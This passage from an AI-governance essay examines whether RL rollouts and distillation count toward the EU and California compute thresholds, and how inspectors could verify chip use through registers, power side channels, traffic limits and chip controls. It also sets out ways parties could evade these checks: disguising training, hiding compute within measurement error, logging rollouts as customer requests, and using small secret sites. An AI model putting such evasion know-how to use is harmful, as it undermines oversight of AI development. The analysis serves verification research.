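Reinforcement learning isn't on the guidelines' list of compute to include. The compute used to update the weights clearly counts. The compute used to generate rollouts, the outputs a model produces during this training, should count too, because rollouts are synthetic data that isn't public. In the guidelines' example, a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten, and the compute for generating all 100 counts.

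A run can fall above or below the EU's threshold depending on whether rollouts count as training compute. In the table, the first version of the run trains on every generated token once. The second trains on one in 13, roughly the ratio implied by INTELLECT-2's figures.

| 10²⁴ FLOP | Every token used | One in 13 used |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 9.0 | 9.0 |
| Updating the weights | 3.0 | 0.75 |
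| Generating rollouts | 1.0 | 3.25 |
| Total without rollouts | 12.0 | 9.75 |
| Total with rollouts | 13.0 | 13.0 |

If a developer didn't count the compute used for its rollouts, the second version would fall just below the threshold. The Commission could clarify whether rollouts count by explicitly adding reinforcement learning to its list.

The European Commission expects an estimate of all planned training before pretraining starts, so a developer that had already planned this reinforcement learning would have to notify at that stage, without waiting for the total to pass 10²⁵. California's law explicitly covers reinforcement learning, but the finished model used only 13% of the compute needed to fall under it.

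The outcome can change if another company does the extra training. Under the guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model becomes a provider if it uses more than a third of the original training compute, here 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. A company that adds 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP therefore becomes a provider, and because it must also count the original training, it takes on the duties for systemic risk. A company that adds 2.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP normally doesn't become a provider, even though the modified model's total is 1.19 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The original developer's own version stays at 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so nobody would have the additional duties unless the Commission stepped in. The Commission could do so because the one-third rule is only indicative, but a series of companies could each add a little less than a third.

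### The argument for counting training compute

Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler made the most detailed case for these laws in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024). Their argument has five main premises:

1. Models trained with more compute tend to be more capable. The formula for loss given earlier supports this for models trained in similar ways. It is weaker across companies and years, because training methods differ.
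2. More capable models can do more harm. This is plausible for general-purpose models, but a small specialized one can also be dangerous. Biden's order had a lower line, 10²³, for models trained mainly on biological sequences.
3. A developer knows roughly how much compute it will use before training starts, because it has to reserve the chips. Test results come later, when the model already exists and someone could steal it.
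4. Outsiders can check the figure, at least in principle, from the number of chips and how long they ran.
5. Compute costs money, so a high threshold spares universities and small companies.

Heim and Koessler conclude that training compute is the best available first filter. They say exceeding the threshold should lead to notification and a closer look at the model, and the results should determine which precautions it needs. They don't argue that compute measures risk well enough to determine those precautions on its own.

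The EU follows this only partly. Its full set of duties applies as soon as a model crosses the compute threshold, and contesting the classification doesn't suspend them. To be released from these duties, the provider has to show that its model isn't among the most advanced, for example with benchmark results. Safety measures don't count, because in the Commission's view the model still poses the risk that they are meant to reduce.

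### More compute for each answer

The philosopher Toby Ord argued in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) that the growth of inference could undermine training-compute thresholds. These thresholds work best if every model uses about the same amount of compute on a task. If users can vary that amount a hundredfold, the same amount of training compute can correspond to very different abilities.

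The example model uses 2 × 10¹⁴ FLOP for an answer of 1,000 tokens and 2 × 10¹⁶ if it reasons for 100,000 tokens first. At 10% utilization and $2 per H100-hour, the longer answer costs about six cents. The extra reasoning may solve a problem that the short answer couldn't, but it doesn't add to the model's training compute. Villalobos and Atkinson estimate that extra inference can often replace about 90% of training compute. By that estimate, a model trained with 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is below the EU's threshold, could sometimes match one trained with 2 × 10²⁵, which is above it.

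Ord separates inference after release from inference during training, such as rollouts or long chains of reasoning that a developer uses to teach the next model. The EU's count already covers most inference during training, so the problem is mainly compute spent after release.

Adding inference compute to the training total would not fix the EU's threshold, because the total would mostly measure how popular a model is. A model doesn't become more dangerous by answering more recipe questions. How much compute it can usefully apply to a single hard task matters much more, and a law could require developers to test for that.

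Ord's own argument also partly supports thresholds. If strong performance depends on a lot of inference compute, someone who steals or downloads the weights needs many chips to get that performance at scale. That limits mass misuse but does little to stop someone who needs only one good answer and can get it for a few cents or a few thousand dollars.

### Distillation, experiments and an aging number

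Distillation trains a small model on a larger model's answers. Suppose the example model generates 5 trillion tokens of private data for a student with 10 billion parameters. Generating the data takes 10²⁴ FLOP and training the student on it takes 3 × 10²³, so the student's total is 1.3 × 10²⁴, about an eighth of the EU's threshold. If the guidelines included the teacher's training, the total would be 1.43 × 10²⁵, which is over the threshold. *EU AI Act systemic-risk designations* (LexisNexis, 2025) lists distillation, greater efficiency and reinforcement learning among the developments that weaken compute thresholds.

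A different company may have trained the student and removed the teacher's safeguards. This weakens the usual reply that a student is rarely better than its teacher overall and that the teacher's developer has already had to assess the risks. New York's legislature tried to address such cases in the version of the RAISE Act it passed in June 2025, which also covered models distilled from frontier models at a cost of more than $5 million.

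The threshold also leaves out most research compute. Based on the shares Denain and Wu estimated, a developer whose $22 million final run just reaches the EU's threshold could be spending about $100–230 million on research compute in total. Much of the rest goes to experiments that the guidelines exclude. This matters less if the law is meant to make released models safe, since a failed experiment harms no users, than if the danger comes from unreleased models that a company uses internally. EU law covers those models only in some cases, such as when they are essential to a service for customers.

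A fixed threshold also becomes outdated. A 2024 study of language models by Ho and colleagues at Epoch AI found that the compute needed for a given level of performance had halved about every eight months. If that continued, matching the performance that took 10²⁵ FLOP in 2023 would take only about 4 × 10²³ FLOP three years later. Meanwhile, leading developers use more compute every year, so the EU's threshold covers many models far behind the best ones. Epoch AI had counted more than 30 models above it by June 2025. In April 2026, Bertuzzi reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models would probably pass it in the following months.

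The Commission can change the threshold without new legislation. MLex reported in 2025 that the Commission was about to brief member states on a plan to do so, and that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to ease the burden on local companies. The Commission's priorities for 2026 included a review of the threshold, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). In April it still hadn't committed to an update, and Article 51 still has the original figure. A higher threshold would spare models that are no longer advanced, but more small, efficient and distilled models would also fall below it.

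The EU can still reach those, because the Commission can designate a model as a systemic risk whatever its training compute. Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 13 Criteria for the Designation of General-Purpose AI models* reproduces the criteria, which include the number of parameters, the training data, test results and the number of users. This power is the best legal answer to Ord's objection and to distillation, but the Commission has to notice the model first. The Commission also gave further work on the criteria a low priority for 2026 (Bertuzzi 2026, *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation*).

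### What other triggers would catch

| Trigger | What it would catch | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute of one model | Large models, before release | Distilled models, and small ones that reason for a long time |
| A company's research spending | Large developers, including their experiments and unreleased models | Companies that copy known methods cheaply |
| Total compute a company holds | Large developers, whatever they use their chips for | Efficient developers with few chips |
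| Measured capability | Any model that does well on a dangerous task, whatever its size | Abilities that the tests don't bring out, and models that nobody tests |
| Revenue, combined with training compute | Established companies with large models | Well-funded laboratories that sell little |

A threshold of $1 billion in annual spending on research compute would have covered OpenAI and Anthropic in 2025 but not MiniMax or Z.ai. Companies would find it hard to avoid the threshold by splitting one training run into several, although accountants would have to agree on what counts as research.

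With a threshold based on total compute, regulators wouldn't have to know whether a chip was training or serving on a given day. However, the threshold would also catch companies that use their chips for advertising or rent them to others. Someone would also have to decide whether chips rented between SpaceX and Anthropic count toward the owner's total or the renter's.

Capability tests come closest to measuring the risk, but they are slow and expensive, and their results depend on how much inference the tester allows. A developer also can't run them until at least part of the training is finished. Heim and Koessler therefore prefer to use compute to decide which models to test. This is sensible for large models, but it misses small models that are dangerous.

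Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan proposed a larger change in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), published by the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank. They would place the main duties on the company instead of on each model. A company would have to show that it manages risk well across its research, security and internal use of AI, and whether the law applies could depend on the company's annual spending on AI research. This fits how developers now work, because one research program produces many models and constantly changes them. It would also cover distilled models and long-reasoning models made by large companies.

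SB 53 already does some of this. Its compute threshold identifies the models, its revenue test identifies the large companies, and its safety framework covers how those companies operate. The revenue test keeps costs down for start-ups but is a poor measure of danger, since a laboratory with billions of dollars from investors and no product would face only the lighter duties. Research spending would be a better test for such a laboratory.

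Company-level duties are probably the better choice if the most dangerous models keep coming from a few companies with very large budgets. They would be much less useful if cheap distillation lets small companies reach the same abilities within months. Regulators would then need to test widely used models whatever their size, as the EU's power of designation allows. A combination of research spending and training compute would cover the largest developers at little extra cost, because they already track both. California will soon have a chance to consider such changes, because SB 53 requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend updates to the law's definitions every year from January 2027.

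## Checking from outside whether chips are training or serving

Under the EU and California laws, developers count their own training compute. Rival countries wouldn't rely on each other's counts, so an agreement between them to limit training would need outside checks. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute propose an agreement in which a coalition led by the United States and China would restrict large training runs and dangerous AI research, while people kept using current AI applications. Inspectors could probably detect a large pretraining run at a known site if nobody disguised it. Reinforcement learning would be much harder to detect, because most of the chips it uses do the same work as chips serving a model to users.

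Interest in slowing AI development grew during 2026. On July 28, over 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", a letter asking the US government to support international work on the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (MLex, *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development*, 2026). In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating among democracies, and seeking coordination with China. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined a law that includes audits and a waiting period before a new model helps build the next one. The proposed wait is 60 to 90 days, and Anthropic has adopted 14 days for itself, as Parekh reports. Amodei still opposes a pause. The White House has taken steps toward an incident hotline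 with China, but the two countries have not agreed on limits to training. Leicht (2026) complains in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* that nobody knows yet what pacing would mean in practice.

### Why counting chips is only a start

The concentrated supply chain makes chips fairly easy to count. TSMC and three memory makers supply nearly all of the leading ones, so their sales records could be used to start a register of each chip's serial number, owner and location. The largest sites are also hard to hide. OpenAI's data centers used 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, and buildings of that size show up in satellite images and power company records.

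Inspectors can check a chip register by sampling. If 5% of the chips registered at a site are missing, checking 59 randomly chosen serial numbers gives a 95% chance of detecting at least one missing chip, whether the site has 10,000 chips or a million.

Chips sold before the register began are a bigger problem. Chipmakers had sold roughly 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. If the register missed 1% of them, the unregistered chips could complete the example training run of 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 21 hours.

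Even a perfect register wouldn't show what the chips were doing. If a company registered 10,000 H100s for serving, it could switch them to training within minutes and finish the same run in 18 days. Researchers have therefore proposed several ways to check how a company uses its chips:

| Method | What the verifier observes | What it can show | Main cost | Maturity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inspections and a chip register | Serial numbers and buildings | How many chips a party has, and where | Staff and access to sites | Usable now, except for untraced older chips |
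| Power measurement | Electricity use of a chip or a whole site | Patterns typical of training | Secure meters at every site | Small experiments and simulations |
| Network limits | Data moving between groups of chips | Whether the groups could train one model together | Less flexible data centers | Existing equipment, but no use in an agreement so far |
| Re-running logged work | A sample of jobs, with inputs and outputs | Whether the operator's logs are true | Trusted chips and access to weights | Research |
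| Controls built into chips | Signed records from the chip | Which software or weights the chip ran | New hardware | Some parts exist |
| Cloud providers' reports | Customers, chips and hours | Who rents enough to train a large model | Customers' privacy | Narrow reporting rules exist |

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) combines methods like these with whistleblower programs. Combining them makes sense because a cheater would have to get past several kinds of check at once.

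### Recognizing training by its power use

Unlike inference, training updates the model's weights. This step mostly moves data and does little arithmetic, so the chip's power use dips briefly in a recognizable way.

Several research teams have tested whether software can use such patterns to tell workloads apart. Rahman and Tajdari used the simplest source of data, the chip's own sensors, which they read once a second (*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, 2026). An operator who controls the software could falsify those readings, so Gargiulo and Kulp clamped an external probe around a GPU's power cables (*Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, 2026). Kimpson used a similar probe to compare a chip's activity with recordings of approved work (*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, 2026). Kimpson, Baker and Graham used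 a single meter to monitor a whole site (*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, 2026).

| Study | Test conditions | Main result | Result against disguises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari | 1,404 runs on nine types of GPU, with up to eight GPUs at once | 98.2% accuracy | 43–87% for the hardest disguises, if new to the software |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | 930 five-second recordings of 17 language models and 25 other workloads on one H200 | 97% accuracy | At least 99% for three disguises and 48–88% for a fourth, all new to the software |
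| Kimpson | 23.4 hours on one H200 with a 168-million-parameter model | Flagged at least 99.9% of training | Caught all 188 periods of hidden training in a day's recordings |
| Kimpson and colleagues | Simulated data centers | Caught at least 96% of runs within five minutes | Caught at least 87% within a day |

These are good results for early experiments, but nobody has published a comparable test on thousands of chips.

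False alarms would also be a serious problem at that scale. Rahman and Tajdari misclassified about 3% of non-training samples, most of them 30 seconds long, as training. At that rate, a million chips that weren't training would produce about 30,000 false alarms in every round of checks. Waiting for repeated alarms would remove many of them, but an unusual workload could trigger the same mistake every time.

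Kimpson recorded one false alarm in 8.8 hours of approved work. The chip was idle for most of that time and served a model for only 28 minutes. There were no false alarms while it was serving, but such a short test can't rule out a rate of about six an hour. At that rate, 10,000 chips would produce about 60,000 false alarms an hour.

Comparing a chip's activity with recordings of approved work makes training harder to hide than looking for known signs of training does, because hidden training must then resemble a particular approved workload instead of just looking unlike training. But an alarm shows only that the chip did something unapproved, which may not be training. Ordinary scientific computing kept the alarm on 99.8% of the time.

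The recordings also need a lot of care. In one check, a system using a recording from a single session flagged 29% of the same approved work on other days. If an operator trained a model while inspectors made the recording, the system could later miss training without any sign of failure. Inspectors would have to supervise the recording and regularly test the system by running known training. A company that serves many models and updates its software often would constantly need new recordings.

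A power meter for a whole site can detect training by the rhythm of its power use. In a large training run, all the chips compute together, then use less power while they exchange results, and this cycle repeats about once a second. Kimpson and colleagues found that a meter taking two readings a second could follow this rhythm even when it sped up or slowed down. Each five-minute check had a 1% chance of a false alarm, or about three a day. Combining the checks reduced this to about one every thousand days per site. However, legitimate work with a similar rhythm, such as processing documents in bulk, could also set off the alarm.

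A determined party could disguise training well enough to weaken all of these methods, though doing so would usually slow training or require more compute. In the tests by Gargiulo and Kulp, disguises cut training speed by 28–69%, so keeping the original speed would take 1.4 to 3.2 times as many chips. Adding a detection rule raised the worst detection result from 48–88% to at least 98%. In a small training test, the disguise that worked best against the simulated site meter required 93% more compute to reach the same model quality.

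Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, warned that governments could easily fool simple classification methods. The newer experiments suggest that fooling them would be harder than Scher and Thiergart expected. But the researchers who ran the experiments chose the disguises themselves, and a government could spend years looking for better ones.

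### Limiting traffic between machines

A verifier could make training impractical instead of trying to recognize it. Scher and Thiergart describe a way to do this with network equipment, inspections and cameras. They consider it one of the most effective near-term ways to show that chips aren't part of a large training run, because the technology exists and inspectors need little access.

One version would divide a serving site into groups of chips, each large enough to hold one copy of a model, and limit the data that can pass between groups. Serving needs very little traffic. The earlier pair of H100s with 240 users sends about 77 kilobytes a second. To train one model together, the groups would normally have to exchange corrections to all the weights after every step. For the 100-billion-parameter example model, at two bytes per weight, that takes:

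200 gigabytes ÷ 77 kilobytes a second ≈ 30 days per step

Even with a limit 100 times as high, each exchange would take seven hours. Some training methods exchange data less often, so the limit would have to stay well below what ordinary training needs.

The size of each group also matters. Suppose an agreement bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. A rack of 72 Blackwell chips is equivalent to at least 160 H100s and could complete such a run alone in about three months at 40% utilization. Inspectors would therefore need another way to check activity within each group. A ban at 10²⁵ FLOP would be easier to enforce, because the same rack would need two and a half years.

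The main drawback for the operator is reduced flexibility. The operator could no longer lend hundreds of serving machines to a training job at night, which is what the limit is meant to prevent.

### Logs, chip controls and cloud records

Inspectors could also ask an operator to log every job with its model, inputs, settings and output. They would re-run randomly chosen jobs on chips they trust and compare the results, allowing for small differences in rounding. If 1% of the log entries are false, re-running 299 random jobs gives a 95% chance of finding at least one false entry. If each job ran for an hour on eight chips, the re-runs would cost less than $5,000 at $2 per chip-hour. It would cost more to build a secure place for the trusted chips, where inspectors could run private models without copying them.

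Re-running jobs doesn't reveal work that the operator left out of the log. Total electricity use might, since every operation takes energy. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, calculate how much hidden work could fit within the uncertainty. In simplified form:

most hidden work = (logged work × uncertainty in its energy per operation + uncertainty in other energy use) ÷ lowest energy per hidden operation

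For example, suppose the logged work uses half of a chip's capacity. Each logged operation takes between 1 and 1.5 units of energy, each hidden one takes at least 1, and other energy use is known exactly. Hidden work could use up to 0.5 × (1.5 − 1) ÷ 1, or 25%, of the chip's capacity. If re-running the logged jobs narrows the range to between 1 and 1.1 units, that maximum falls to 5%. Hidden work must also fit into the time that logged work leaves free.

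Measurements on Nvidia A100s gave a worst case of 116% of capacity. The figure can exceed 100% because chips run some number formats faster than others. A meter alone is therefore almost useless for measuring total compute. With re-running and the strictest other conditions, the worst case fell to 5.9%, but 5.9% of the peak capacity of 100,000 H100s could still complete the example training run in 12 days.

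Controls built into chips could close some of these gaps. In 2023, the researcher Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips regularly store a digital fingerprint of the weights they hold. The fingerprint stays the same while a machine serves a finished model and changes during training. Rahman and Tajdari write that their own method would need the hardware to provide sensor readings the operator can't alter, signed transmission of those readings, and protection for the monitoring software.

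Current chips don't offer all of this, and designing a new chip takes a year or longer. But if the world's stock of AI compute keeps tripling every year, chips with such controls could make up two-thirds of it a year after they reach full production. Building trust in these chips may take longer than engineering them. China suspected the H20 of having a backdoor, and would probably be just as suspicious of an American chip that reports on its user.

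Cloud providers already know who rents their chips and for how long. A run of 10²⁴ FLOP takes about 350,000 H100-hours, or $700,000 at $2 an hour, so it would stand out on most customers' bills. Providers can also trust the chips' built-in sensors more than an inspector could, because a customer controls only its own software and can't change the readings. If a customer split its work among several providers, the providers would have to compare records.

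Reports from cloud companies are much less useful when the developer owns the data center, as Google does, because the company would be reporting on itself. An agreement would therefore need inspectors in those data centers.

### The hardest case

In reinforcement learning, most chips may never update a weight. In the earlier example with 1,000 H100s for updates and 2,700 for rollouts, a perfect training detector would identify only the 1,000. In INTELLECT-2, where volunteers' machines generated the rollouts, only 18% of the compute would have looked like training. At that share, a run that used 10²⁴ FLOP would appear to have used 1.8 × 10²³.

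None of the four studies of power use reports a result for reinforcement learning. The site meter is used to detect a cycle of about one second, but a reinforcement learning step can take many minutes. The updates might still produce the faster cycle, but a site that only generates rollouts would have no updates to detect. Rollouts might also pass as ordinary decoding in Kimpson's comparison with approved recordings.

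Re-running logged jobs also wouldn't reveal a training rollout logged as a customer's request, because it would produce the same answer when inspectors repeated it. They would have to find out whether a real customer had asked the question, which could expose private conversations. The large batches typical of rollouts might give them a reason to investigate, but bulk inference for business customers can look similar.

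Changes to the weights are a better sign. A serving machine may keep the same model for weeks, while a rollout machine needs new weights after every step or every few steps. Shavit's fingerprints would show these changes if the operator couldn't forge them. A network limit could also slow a run that depends on frequent weight updates, without identifying it. At 77 kilobytes a second, INTELLECT-2's 14-minute transfer of new weights would take more than nine days. The operator could send only the changes to the weights, as Fireworks AI does, so inspectors would have to account for these smaller transfers when setting the limit. They could approve the occasional large transfer when a company installs a new model for its users.

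Traffic limits and weight fingerprints are therefore more promising for this case than power meters, although neither has been tested realistically. They would still miss one kind of preparation for training. A company can save the answers its model gives to users and later train another model on them. The hardware behaves normally while the first model produces those answers, because that model is serving users. Inspectors would have to find the site where the second model is trained.

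### Whether a slowdown has to wait for better tools

Optimists argue that governments don't need perfect technology. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* proposes that inspectors from the United States and China work inside leading AI companies, with broad physical access and permission to read internal messages, work logs, code and data on chip use. This would help with reinforcement learning, because inspectors could tell from the code and messages why a machine was generating answers. Governments also wouldn't have to wait for a new generation of chips.

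Amodei calls embedded evaluators the key step for verifying commitments and compares them to supervisors who work inside banks. Anthropic has begun working with such evaluators. Critics such as Karpf (*Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, 2026) question whether the AI industry should regulate itself. Inspectors chosen by a rival government would be more independent, but companies would be much less willing to let them in.

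Sceptics doubt that inspectors would find secret sites. A thousand H100s could complete a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP in about 15 days. With servers and cooling, they would use roughly 1.4 megawatts, about as much as 1,200 American homes. Satellite images are unlikely to reveal a site that small. CNAS's middle estimate is that 140,000 chips were smuggled into China in 2024 alone.

Supporters can reply that one hidden run of this size matters less than a whole secret research program. Experiments use most of a leading developer's research compute, and a program with 100,000 H100s would need around 140 megawatts and engineers who might report it. This is a good answer if only frontier models are dangerous, but a weaker one if a small run can improve a model that someone has already trained.

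Small sites become more dangerous as AI training needs less compute. If the compute needed for a given level of performance keeps halving every eight months, results that take 10²⁴ FLOP today will take an eighth of that in two years. About 125 H100s could then achieve them in two weeks. Scher and colleagues' proposal tries to slow this decline by restricting research as well as training. But research is harder to monitor than a data center, because a new training method can start as an idea and a small experiment. An agreement could also lower its compute limit over time, though inspectors would then have to cover many more sites.

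These two objections matter more for a long agreement than a short one. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, thinks making AI risks very small would take many years of slower development. The American lead over China isn't nearly that long, so Lifland expects an international agreement to be necessary. If that is right, verification would have to keep working while the compute needed for a dangerous model fell substantially.

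The third objection is that inspection would leak trade secrets. Inspectors who can read code and messages could learn a company's unpublished training methods. Supporters of technical monitoring reply that inspectors can measure power or count chips without access to code or weights. That is mostly true for slow measurements of a whole site. Detailed measurements of single chips are riskier, because researchers have used physical signals from chips to recover parts of a model's design and weights, as Gargiulo and Kulp acknowledge. Inspectors could analyze detailed recordings in a secure room and take away only the result, but both countries would have to trust the equipment in that room.

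Governments could therefore start with a chip register, inspections and site meters at the largest known data centers while engineers test the other methods. Anyone secretly doing a large pretraining run at one of those sites would then risk getting caught. These measures would not yet be enough for an agreement that depends on finding every small training run or reinforcement learning rollout.
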